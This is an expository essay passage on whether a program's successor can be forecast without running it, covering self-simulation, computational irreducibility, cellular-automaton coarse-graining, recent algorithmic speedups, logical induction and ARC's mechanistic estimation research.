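Wolpert's self-simulation lemma shows that a computer can finish simulating the whole universe it belongs to, including itself, even though this seems to require an endless regress of simulations. For a fixed time Δt (read "delta t"), such as a million steps after the start, g(Δt, w, n) is an ordinary computation with two inputs, the starting environment w and the starting program n. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program k that takes w and outputs g(Δt, w, k). If someone loads k into the computer at time 0, the computer will eventually halt with a full description of the universe at time Δt, including its own memory at that time. This works for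 every starting environment, but each choice of Δt requires its own program.

However, Wolpert proves in a further lemma that the computer always halts after Δt if the environment has more than one possible state. The proof assumes the opposite, that the computer has halted by Δt. Its memory would then have stopped changing, so at Δt it would contain exactly the output. But the output has to describe both the environment and the memory at Δt, so it would be too long to fit in the memory. If the memory held a million bits and the description of the environment took 1,000, the output would be at least 1,001,000 bits long.

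If the computer finishes later, there is no contradiction, because its memory may have grown since Δt. A quine avoids the problem in a similar way, because it prints the text it started with, and that text doesn't have to include the printout.

The length argument applies only to a complete description of the state. A computer could correctly forecast part of its own future by writing a 0 in one memory cell, outputting that the cell will contain 0 at time Δt, and leaving the cell unchanged until then. Wolpert also leaves open how long the delay has to be compared with Δt, and how quickly a computer could simulate itself approximately.

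The lemma guarantees less than it may appear to, as several examples that Wolpert describes as "cheating" show. In the crudest one, the computer does nothing until time Δt and then copies down the state of its environment. Wolpert can exclude this by requiring that nothing from the environment reach the computer after an early step. But a computer that meets this requirement can still cheat:

1. At the start, it stores the number Δt, a copy of the environment's starting state, and a counter set to 0.
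2. It adds 1 to the counter at every step and changes nothing else, until the counter reaches Δt.
3. It then makes a note of its own internal state at that moment, and uses a second copy of the starting environment to compute what the environment's state was at time Δt.

When the computer finishes, its memory matches the complete state of the universe at time Δt. It didn't have to simulate itself to get its own part right, because it had only counted, and it began working out the environment's state only after Δt had passed. This still fully meets Wolpert's definition of self-simulation.

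In another version, the computer works continuously instead of waiting. It records its own internal state, computes the environment's state at that moment, then records its new internal state, and so on. At the end of each round, its memory matches the state of the whole universe at the end of the previous round. The computer therefore produces a complete and accurate record of itself and its surroundings, but the record always describes the past and never predicts the future.

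### From self to successor

A successor is a different program from the system that builds it, so most of the difficulty of self-simulation doesn't arise. If the successor's run doesn't include the forecast, a simulation of the successor doesn't contain another simulation of that run. The simulation ends after s times as many steps as the run takes.

The full regress returns only if the successor simulates the same run that the forecaster is trying to forecast. Containing the forecaster's code isn't enough. A successor might keep the forecaster as a subroutine and use it on other programs. A simulation of the successor would then have to simulate those forecasts too, but it would still finish if they do. The successor might also use the forecaster on its own planned successor, which might do the same for the next one. Each generation would then add a layer, as in Jones's factorial program.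 With a tenfold overhead per layer, three layers would multiply the number of steps by 1,000, but the process would end with the first generation that makes no forecast.

Zhang and colleagues describe a self-improving program that simulates its own text for a limited number of steps, scores the result, edits the text, and outputs the edited version as its successor. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself only if it starts with this structure, and they find no evidence that current language models have it in full. The program can judge its successor by running the edited text on its simulator, which is ordinary simulation of another program and doesn't require the program to simulate itself.

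A forecast can also fail because the successor reacts to it. Suppose the successor reads a forecast of whether it will output 0 or 1 before producing its output. It can respond in four ways: always output 0, always output 1, repeat the forecast, or output the opposite. Any forecast is correct if the successor repeats it, and a correct forecast is impossible only if the successor outputs the opposite.

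Aaronson's Alice avoids this danger by hiding her prediction from Bob until he has acted. Besides the sealed envelope, Aaronson suggests a cryptographic commitment, in which Alice sends Bob an encrypted prediction that she can no longer change and gives him the key after he has acted. The precaution is even simpler with a program, because whoever runs the test can leave the forecast out of the successor's input.

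Aaronson concludes that the obstacles to predicting Bob that deserve attention are physical, because Alice may be unable to learn enough about his brain without destroying it. This obstacle hardly applies to a predecessor that wrote the successor's program and can read every line of it.

Alice's method works because she predicts Bob and he doesn't predict her. Wolpert's earlier paper, *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, proved that two distinguishable computers can't each predict the other infallibly. Two computers are distinguishable if any input to one can occur together with any input to the other. A computer is infallible about another if, for every yes-or-no question about the other's answer, it has some input that guarantees a correct reply.

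In the proof, someone asks the first computer what the second will answer, and asks the second for the opposite of what the first will answer. Asking both questions at once is possible because the computers are distinguishable. The two answers are the same if the first computer is right and different if the second is right, so at least one of the computers is wrong.

This argument doesn't depend on how the computers work, so the theorem holds even for infinitely fast computers, for computers that are isolated from each other, and for a computer whose input already contains the right answer. It also limits any single computer that the universe has room to copy, because the computer and its copy can't both be infallible about each other. Wolpert concludes that no such computer can be certain of predicting every other system correctly before the event.

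Like the diagonal argument, this proof shows that one failure exists, but not how common failures are. Its standard for infallibility is also very strict. A single input to the first computer must guarantee a correct reply whatever input the second one receives, whereas a forecaster in the running example knows which 1,000 problems the successor will face. The theorem also allows infallible prediction in one direction, and Wolpert gives an example of one computer predicting another this way. A predecessor could therefore be infallible about its successor, provided the successor couldn't predict it infallibly in return.

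Aaronson's condition is the hardest for a predecessor to meet. It requires Alice to have slightly more computing power than Bob, but a predecessor usually has less than its successor. In the running example, the predecessor has only a thousandth of the steps that the successor spends on the test, so it would have to skip at least 99.9% of the successor's work.

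## When does one particular program admit no shortcut?

The diagonal argument limits forecasters that must handle every program, but a predecessor usually needs to forecast only the successor it has just designed. A table of the successor's answers is a fast, correct forecaster for the 1,000 problems in the test, just as it is for a single input. However, filling in the table would normally take the 10^12 steps that the forecast was supposed to save.

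The claim that a program has no shortcut is useful only if it covers infinitely many inputs, or infinitely many moments of a process that never stops. In either case, no finite table can hold all the answers, so a single forecaster has to work them out.

### Wolfram's idea and a formal version of it

The physicist Stephen Wolfram came to this question in the 1980s through cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates all the cells at once, setting each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 such rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some of them, such as Rule 30, produce patterns that look random.

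Wolfram conjectured that most processes with such complicated behaviour are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find their nth state is to go through the n − 1 states before it. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) object that this definition is too strict if taken literally. A program could run the automaton with every 0 and 1 swapped and swap them back at the end. It would never produce the automaton's own earlier states, but it would do just as much work.

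Their definition allows for such disguises. It concerns a function f, where f(n) could be the nth state of an automaton:

1. An enumerating machine computes f(n) and writes down f(1), f(2) and so on in order along the way. Let T(n) be the time taken by an efficient one, which no other enumerating machine beats by more than a constant factor.
2. A machine is an approximation of an enumerating machine if it writes a series of results r1, r2, …, rn in order, and one fixed decoder can turn each result ri into f(i). The decoding time must be negligible compared with T(i)/i, the average time per value.
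3. The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes it is an approximation in this sense.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no machine can compute an irreducible function f faster than the efficient enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. We can modify any machine that computes f to run the decoder on each ri as soon as it writes that ri. The modified machine writes every value of f in order, so it is an enumerating machine and needs about T(n) steps. The n decodings take a negligible part of that time, so the original machine also needs about T(n) steps.

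The proof is short because the definition already assumes the hard part. Applying the theorem to an automaton requires showing that every program that computes its states goes through the same sequence of steps, perhaps in encoded form. Nobody has shown this for any function. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) calls the existence of computationally irreducible functions an open mathematical problem. The hierarchy theorems provide functions that take a long time to compute, but they don't show that a program has to compute the earlier values first.

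### Functions with no fastest program

The definition also assumes that f has a fastest program, at least up to a constant factor. Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem shows that some functions don't. For any speed-up, such as reducing t steps to log2 t (10^12 steps to about 40), there is a function with yes-or-no values for which every program can be sped up by that much. If one program takes t(n) steps, another takes at most log2 t(n) on all sufficiently large inputs, a third speeds up the second in the same way, and so on without end.

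Blum's function is defined by diagonalization. The method for computing it goes through a list of all programs and contradicts each one that runs too fast, and the limit for "too fast" is much higher near the start of the list. Most of the computing time therefore goes into simulating the first few programs. But the function needs to contradict each program only once, so a finite table can record what happens with the first k programs. A program with this table can skip the slowest simulations, and a longer table lets it skip more.

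The table is difficult to fill in because a program that has stayed above the limit so far may still run too fast on a later input, and no general method can determine whether it will. The faster program exists, but a system might have no way to find it.

*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) reports a widespread belief that no natural problem behaves like this. Leonid Levin proved that a best program exists, up to a constant factor, for a wide class of problems whose solutions are quicker to check than to find. Levin's program runs all possible programs side by side and checks their outputs. The constant makes it useless in practice, since a 1,000-bit program gets roughly one step in every 2^1000.

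Charles Bennett's logical depth is another way to rule out programs that just print a stored answer. The depth of a string is the time a universal machine takes to produce it from its shortest description, or from one only a few bits longer. A string of a million 0s is shallow. So is a string of a million random bits, because its shortest description is essentially the bits themselves, which can be printed quickly. A deep string has a short description, but computing the string from it takes a long time. A program that stores a deep string can print it quickly, but is too long to qualify under the definition.

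Depth seems close to what irreducibility is meant to capture, but Zwirn and Delahaye reject it as a definition because a short answer can't be deep, no matter how much work it takes to find. For example, the successor's test score is a number from 0 to 1,000, which fits in ten bits, and a program can print ten bits in almost no time. Depth also allows a different shortest program for each state, whereas a forecaster is one program that has to work for all of them.

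### Rule 90 and Rule 110

In Rule 90, a cell's new value is the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Finding a single cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation requires two cells from the step before, three from the step before that, and so on back to 1,024 cells at the first step. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 1,024 = 524,800 cell updates.

Rule 90 can be computed much faster than by running every step. After two steps, a cell's value is the exclusive-or of its neighbours' values after one step. The left neighbour's value combines the starting values of the cell itself and the cell two places to its left, and the right neighbour's value combines those of the cell itself and the cell two places to its right. The cell's own starting value appears twice and cancels out, so two steps of Rule 90 give the same result as one step that uses the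 cells two places away instead of the adjacent ones.

By the same argument, two of these double steps combine into one step that reaches four places away. Further doubling extends the reach to eight places, and to 1,024 after ten doublings in all. The cell after 1,024 steps is therefore the exclusive-or of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right, so one operation replaces about 525,000.

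Other numbers of steps need a few more operations. To go 1,000 steps ahead, for example, one can make six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps. Each jump doubles the number of starting cells involved, so the answer is the exclusive-or of 64 cells.

No such cancellation is known for Rule 110. A cell becomes 0 if it and both neighbours are 1, or if it and its right neighbour are 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, so a starting row can encode any program and its input, and the automaton will then run the program. A forecaster that was fast for every starting row would therefore be fast for every program, which the hierarchy theorems rule out.

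This is the best evidence that any elementary automaton lacks a shortcut, but it has two gaps. First, the automaton takes more steps than the program it encodes, so a shortcut that saves less than this overhead could still exist. Second, universality is a property of the automaton over all starting rows, so particular rows can still have shortcuts. A row that encodes the program for adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10^12 has one, because the sum has a formula. The row with a single 1, which Zwirn and Delahaye study, may have one too.

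Researchers disagree about whether Rule 110 is irreducible because they define the term differently. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call it irreducible because it is universal, while Zwirn lists it as an unproved candidate. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, equates irreducibility with undecidability, which means that no algorithm can answer every question about what the automaton will eventually do, such as whether a pattern will ever die out. But anyone can compute the automaton's state after a fixed number of steps, such as 1,024. A forecaster of a successor that runs for a limited time needs to answer only this second kind of question.

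### What the forecaster knows

Whether a shortcut is available can also depend on who is making the forecast. Take a program that starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 253. It computes 2^(2^10), or 2^1024, modulo 253. The successive remainders are 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71, so the answer is 71. (Squaring is already a shortcut compared with doubling 1,023 times.)

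Someone who knows that 253 = 11 × 23 can do it differently. By Euler's theorem, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 exponents. Subtracting 4 × 220 from 1,024 leaves 144, so 2^1024 has the same remainder as 2^144. Since 144 = 128 + 16, we can multiply the remainders of 2^128 and 2^16, which are 36 and 9, to get 324. Subtracting 253 gives the answer, 71.

This saves almost nothing, because finding 2^144 still takes seven squarings and a multiplication. But suppose the program squares 10^12 times, and the modulus is a 2,000-bit product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can first reduce the exponent, 2^(10^12), which takes about 40 squarings. The reduced exponent has at most 2,000 bits, so raising 2 to that power takes about 2,000 more squarings. The total is around 2,040 squarings instead of a trillion. If the program ran a thousand times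 longer, this person would need only about ten more squarings, while everyone else would need a thousand times as many.

Cryptographers use this difference to make time-lock puzzles. The person who sets the puzzle chooses the primes and can get the answer right away, but anyone else is supposed to have to do every squaring. Nobody has proved that they must. They could factor the modulus, which is easy for 253, or there could be a shortcut that doesn't use the factors.

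A predecessor might have similar knowledge of its successor. Suppose one part of the successor sorts a million numbers by a slow method that takes about 5 × 10^11 comparisons. A predecessor that knows this part sorts correctly can forecast its exact output with a fast sorting method that takes about 2 × 10^7 comparisons. Without that knowledge, it would have only a long program that moves numbers around. But a predecessor has this advantage only if it knows why the design works. If it found the successor by trial and error, it may have the program's full text but understand it no better than anyone else.

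### Forecasting only the coarse features

A forecaster that can't predict every cell of an automaton may still be able to predict a simplified version of it. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched systematically for such simplifications, called coarse-grainings. They grouped cells into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single symbol. A coarse-graining works if the symbols follow a rule of their own. For every starting row, simplifying the row and applying the new rule once must give exactly the same result as running the original automaton for N steps and then simplifying.

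They found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some that look irreducible. They found none for the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and 0–1 reversals.

Rule 146, for instance, produces random-looking patterns. A cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and gave a block the symbol 1 only if all three cells were 1. The new symbols follow Rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1. This works because three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row, so over three steps a block of 1s can arise only from nine 1s in a row, which make up three full blocks.

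Replacing N cells with one and N steps with one reduces the number of updates by a factor of about N^2, or nine for blocks of three. The reduction is far larger here because Rule 128 has a shortcut of its own. Three neighbouring cells in Rule 146 are all 1 after 999 steps if and only if the 2,001 starting cells that could affect them were all 1, so checking those cells replaces about a million updates. However, the simplified picture leaves out everything that makes Rule 146 look random. Its forecast is nearly useless for a typical row, because the chance that 2,001 random cells are all 1 is one in 2^2001, so the answer is practically always no.

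Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of lost information. Irrelevant differences between blocks disappear after a few steps, so merging those blocks doesn't affect the long-run forecast, but it may not simplify much. In Rule 110, it removes only one of the 64 possible blocks of six cells and 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of twelve. Relevant differences can have effects that spread through the automaton indefinitely. Rule 128 leaves out these differences, which is why it can be so much simpler than Rule 146.

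Rule 110 also has a coarse-graining to Rule 0, in which every cell becomes 0 after one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld mapped the block 01010 to 1 and every other five-cell block to 0. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so the forecast is correct, but it predicts only that this pattern won't appear after the start. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, point out that coarse-graining to Rule 0 always amounts to finding a pattern that never occurs. The count of 240 therefore includes some very weak forecasts.

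Some simplifications are more useful. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Replacing each pair of cells with the number of cars in it gives a three-symbol automaton that shows where the traffic jams are and how they move, without tracking individual cars. A developer would want this kind of forecast, but it works only if the quantity of interest follows a rule of its own, and there is no reason to expect that of most quantities.

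Finding a coarse-graining can also take a lot of computation. For blocks of N cells, there are 2^(2^N) − 2 ways to assign each block a 0 or 1 without giving them all the same symbol. There are 65,534 ways for N = 4, where Israeli and Goldenfeld's search for two-symbol versions stopped, and about 3.4 × 10^38 for N = 7. Song and Grochow reached N = 7 on a laptop by abandoning each partial assignment as soon as it broke the condition for a coarse-graining. They found 56 more coarse-grainings between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells. So some earlier searches failed to find a simplification only because they lacked computing power, and Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that their 16 failures had the same cause.

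### How good is the evidence for irreducibility?

For most candidates, the evidence is that people have looked for a shortcut and not found one. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard they looked, and some candidates turn out to have shortcuts. The first function on Zwirn and Delahaye's list is 2^n written in base 10. An enumerating machine has to write out every power of 2 up to 2^n, with up to about 0.3n digits each, so it takes on the order of n^2 steps. Repeated squaring skips nearly all of these powers, and with fast multiplication it takes only n steps times some logarithmic factors. By Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem, 2^n is not irreducible. The next function on the list, n!, fails in a similar way, because a program can multiply the numbers from 1 to n in pairs, then multiply the products in pairs, and so on, without computing the smaller factorials.

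Langton's ant shows that a process can look irreducible at first and later become predictable. The ant moves on a grid of black and white squares, turning right on black and left on white, and changes the colour of each square as it leaves. According to Zwirn, its path seems random for about 10,000 steps, then repeats a pattern of 104 steps forever, which carries the ant away in a straight line. On a blank grid, its position after a trillion steps is then easy to calculate. An observer who stopped watching after 5,000 steps would have seen no sign of this pattern.

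Computer scientists had searched much harder for shortcuts to a few standard problems, and for each they had adopted the working assumption that no shortcut existed. In October 2026, three of these assumptions turned out to be false.

Two of them concerned problems that have simple textbook algorithms. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to 0, and the textbook method takes about n^2 steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the textbook method takes about n^3 steps. Decades of work had improved these times only by factors smaller than any fixed power of n. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) reduced them to n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered.

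Both problems were already known to reduce to computing selected entries of a product of two matrices. Fast multiplication methods take too long because they compute every entry, and computing the selected entries one at a time is also too slow. The new algorithm follows an old fast method but performs only the operations that the selected entries require. It finds part of an output in less time than writing down the whole output would take. Ideally, a forecaster of a property would do the same.

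Earlier proofs that no faster algorithm existed applied only to programs restricted to certain operations, such as comparing the lengths of paths. The new algorithm uses other operations. More algorithms followed quickly, so shortcuts were evidently not rare, even though decades had passed without one. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a simpler version within days, with a smaller speedup. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different algorithm for 3SUM.

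The third assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that any algorithm needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some constant ε greater than 0. The algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic take 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, which is less than 2^(εn) for every such ε when n is large enough.

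This result also speeds up forecasting whether any run of a program that guesses will succeed. Such a program may guess at each of its t steps, so it has up to about 2^t possible runs, and the standard method was to try them all. Strassle (2026) shows in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* that the new algorithms reduce the exponent in the running time from the order of t to the order of t log log t/√(log t) for every such program on a multitape Turing machine.

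Many claims that other problems are hard rested on these assumptions. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, recovers many of the lower bounds for geometric problems from a different hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recover many bounds that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with little change, from an older and weaker hypothesis. That hypothesis dates from 1990 and rules out only algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for some constant ε greater than 0. Both replacement hypotheses are also unproved.

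But the new shortcuts save very little on problems of any realistic size. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones. For problems with as many conditions as variables, the original version overtakes them at about 2^33,858 conditions. Majdoddin's improvements reduced this to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

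For a list of n numbers, the 3SUM algorithm reduces the number of steps by a factor of n^0.0008, ignoring constants. With a million numbers, this reduces the steps by about 1%. Halving them would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. The predecessor in the running example needs a reduction by a factor of 1,000, which would require a list of 10^3750 numbers.

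## Can probabilities and averages be had without running the program?

Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π can still estimate that it has about a one in ten chance of being a 7. This estimate requires no computation, and it is accurate over a long list of digits because about a tenth of them are 7s. Similarly, a forecaster that is allowed to answer with a probability or an average might need less computation than running the successor, even if there is no shortcut to the exact output of the successor's program.

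### Prices for unproved statements

If a program is deterministic, a probability for its output reflects only the calculation that the forecaster hasn't done. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) contrast this uncertainty with uncertainty about something unseen, such as a coin toss, which thinking alone can't settle.

Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about a coin toss, but not about the result of a calculation no one has done yet. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who obeyed the rule would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything.

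Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard, which they describe as a market. Each statement about numbers or programs has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the price of the share is the probability of the statement. The market sets new prices every day, while a slow process proves one theorem after another and so settles old bets. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit it, meaning make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. (A polynomial-time trader takes at most about n^k steps on day n, for some fixed k.)

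Suppose a program's output is always below 100, but the program needs 2^n steps on input n. On day n, a trader can write down the statement "the output on input n is below 100" almost at once, long before the run could finish. If the market kept pricing these statements at 60 cents, a trader with $6 could buy ten shares, collect $10 when the runs finish, and buy more shares, and its profits would grow forever. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth statement on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows.

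The criterion covers every polynomial-time trader, including one that bets on this pattern, so nobody has to know beforehand that the pattern holds. The same is true of any pattern of true statements that a program can write out in polynomial time.

The traders have no pattern to bet on in the distant digits of π. The digits must be distant because a trader can compute the nth digit in polynomial time. Suppose that on day n the market prices the statement that digit number 2^n is a 7, and that the price stays at 15 cents. A trader could sell one share a day, pay out $1 about one time in ten, and make an average profit of 5 cents per share. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying. So the price has to settle near 10 cents, provided that no polynomial-time method picks out the 7s better than chance.

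A diagonal program does less damage to a market than to a forecaster that must answer yes or no. Suppose that each day a program D outputs 1 if that day's price for "D outputs 1" is below 50 cents, and 0 otherwise. If the price stayed at 40 cents, D would output 1 and buyers would profit. If it stayed at 60 cents, D would output 0 and sellers would profit. The price therefore converges to 50 cents. Traders' orders must change gradually with the price, so none can profit from the tiny gap that remains. But a 50% forecast doesn't help anyone who needs to know D's output.

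The market needs more time than the traders for this to work. If it computed its prices in polynomial time, a trader could compute them too. The trader would then know whether the price would be above or below 50 cents and gain at least 50 cents on every share. So no logical inductor can run in polynomial time.

The guarantees are little help in forecasting a successor because they hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. A logical inductor could assign bad probabilities to its first million statements, and a test of the successor might have only 1,000 problems. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, but it uses computation inefficiently and can't direct it toward particular questions. They call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical.

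### No predictor keeps up with all its rivals

A practical forecaster would have a fixed time bound and, ideally, would be the best possible within that bound. A theorem rules out one version of this ideal.

The theorem concerns predictors that assign a probability to each successive bit of a sequence. Multiplying these gives the probability that a predictor assigns to the first n bits. One predictor dominates another if the probability it gives to the correct bits is always at least some fixed fraction of the other's, such as a thousandth, however long the sequence gets. According to the theorem, no predictor that runs in O(f(n)) time can dominate all the predictors that run within that bound.

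The proof for f(n) = 2^n uses a sequence of random-looking bits. Computing bit n takes k × 2^n steps, where k is the number of times 2 divides n. Bit 6 takes 2^6 steps, and bit 16 takes 4 × 2^16, because 16 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2. The proof assumes that nobody can predict a bit better than chance in less time than it takes to compute it this way.

Suppose a predictor L takes 3 × 2^n steps for bit n. It can compute every bit whose position can be divided evenly by 2 at most three times, and has to guess the others, which are bits 16, 32, 48 and so on. A rival that takes 4 × 2^n steps is still within O(2^n), and it can also compute the bits whose positions can be divided evenly by 2 exactly four times, such as 16, 48 and 80. The first 1,000 bits include 31 of these, and L gives each a probability of 1/2, so the rival's probability for those 1,000 bits is 2^31 times L's, or about two billion times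 as high. The ratio grows without limit as the sequence gets longer, so L doesn't dominate the rival. The same argument works for any other constant in place of 3.

Domination is a demanding standard, though. L would still get about 969 of the first 1,000 bits right, compared with about 984 for the rival, a difference most users would hardly notice. The theorem also leaves open whether a predictor whose running time grows faster than f(n) could dominate every predictor that runs in O(f(n)) time.

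### Averages from the structure of a program

Sampling can estimate a successor's average performance, but a precise estimate takes many runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and estimating a success rate to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 runs. Rare events are harder to estimate, since a sample of a million runs will usually contain no case of something that happens once in a billion.

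The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, is looking for ways to use a program's structure to estimate probabilities and averages with less computation than sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each condition holds for one output in a million, so if they are independent, all three hold for one in 10^18. Finding such an output by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about 3 million runs.

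These figures give only rough estimates, since a million runs contain about one case of a one-in-a-million event. With 100 times as many runs, each probability would be accurate to about 10%, and the advantage over sampling would be just as large. But the saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If the same fault in the successor caused all three, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10^12.

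In another of ARC's examples, a small circuit computes (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3). If the bits are random, both bits in a pair are 1 with probability 1/4, and multiplying the two probabilities as if the pairs were independent gives 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because x2 belongs to both pairs and only three bits have to be 1. A better estimator has to account for the shared bit, and large networks have many such overlaps.

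ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the program, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but one of its researchers gives an example. Every whole number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to find the average score.

Suppose 1,000 numbers are chosen at random from a range of 2^30, and 520 score +1 while 480 score −1. Their total is 40, so sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could start from the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's score carries no information about another's. It would then expect the remaining scores to cancel out, so its estimate for the whole range would be 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. The presumption is a good one here because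 mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero as the range grows. In other cases, an estimator that started from a wrong presumption would do far worse than sampling.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that such failures always have a reason, and that an estimator that receives the reason as advice can do at least as well as sampling. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. For any type of network or program, there should be an estimator that works for every choice of the parameters (the numbers that training sets), given suitable advice about their structure. The advice may be at most a constant factor longer than the parameters themselves. For every error tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

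1. It takes at most about as long as running the network on 1/ε^2 inputs.
2. Its squared error is on average no larger than the error from sampling 1/ε^2 inputs.
3. It is mechanistic.

Without a further restriction, the advice could be the average itself. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a random context and a remainder, and asks for the average over the remainder for a given context. Short advice can't list the answers for all contexts, so it has to describe how the network works.

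The principle requires only that an estimator match random sampling, because some programs have too little structure for it to do much better. Suppose a program's output depends on just 10 of its input bits, and its outputs for the 1,024 settings of those bits are as good as random. An estimator with time for 512 runs can check half of the settings and assume the outputs for the rest split evenly between 0 and 1. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples, so understanding the structure only halves the error. ARC expects much larger savings for trained networks, which have more structure.

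The most ambitious case is a universal machine, restricted to programs that stop within a million steps. The principle requires a single estimator that works for every such program, given advice about it, and finding that estimator would also prove the principle for every other type of network. In a version without advice, the program is random. As the estimator gets more time, its answers must converge to the right average for every program, so it would have to search for each program's structure without help. ARC has not proved either version.

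Neither version would contradict the hierarchy theorems, because the principle saves no time in computing a single output. If a program has only one possible output in each context, one run gives the exact average. The estimator then has to be exact too, and the first condition allows it about as much time as the run takes.

ARC has tested the principle on several problems with random ingredients. One is estimating how many variable settings satisfy a random list of 3-SAT conditions. The estimator in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* takes in one condition at a time and simplifies its description of the satisfying settings after each one, so the description never gets too long. Like coarse-graining, this saves work by discarding detail, but it has to allow some error. The method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. ARC has made less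 progress on the permanent of a random matrix, which is a sum over all the ways to choose one entry from each row and column.

### Wide random networks

ARC's clearest success so far came in May 2026 with *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of neural network. Each layer has n artificial neurons, where n is the network's width. A layer multiplies the n numbers it receives by an n × n table of weights, and an operation called ReLU then replaces every negative result with 0. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the estimator receives the weights of the particular network it analyses. The task is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs from a normal distribution (a bell curve).

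Running the network on one input takes about n^2 multiplications per layer. Sampling needs about 1/ε^2 inputs to reach a typical error of ε, so for a network of fixed depth it takes on the order of n^2/ε^2 steps.

For a single neuron, a formula gives the average directly. If a neuron receives numbers from the standard normal distribution, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling would take over 300,000 inputs for a typical error of 0.001.

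Cumulant propagation extends such formulas to the whole network. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the neurons' values, and the second-order ones measure how much each neuron varies and how pairs of neurons vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from the normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The algorithm has four steps:

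1. Start with the cumulants of the input, where each number has variance 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each table of weights, multiply and add the cumulants to get those of the weighted sums.
3. At each ReLU, replace the operation with a polynomial approximation, compute the new cumulants, and drop the terms that contribute least.
4. After the last layer, read off the average.

Wide networks suit this method because each neuron adds up many nearly independent numbers. Such sums are close to normally distributed, so a few orders of cumulants describe most of their distribution. In a network of width n, tracking the cumulants up to order K gives a squared error on the order of 1/n^K. But there are about n^K cumulants of order K, so a network of width 256 has about 65,000 of second order and 17 million of third order.

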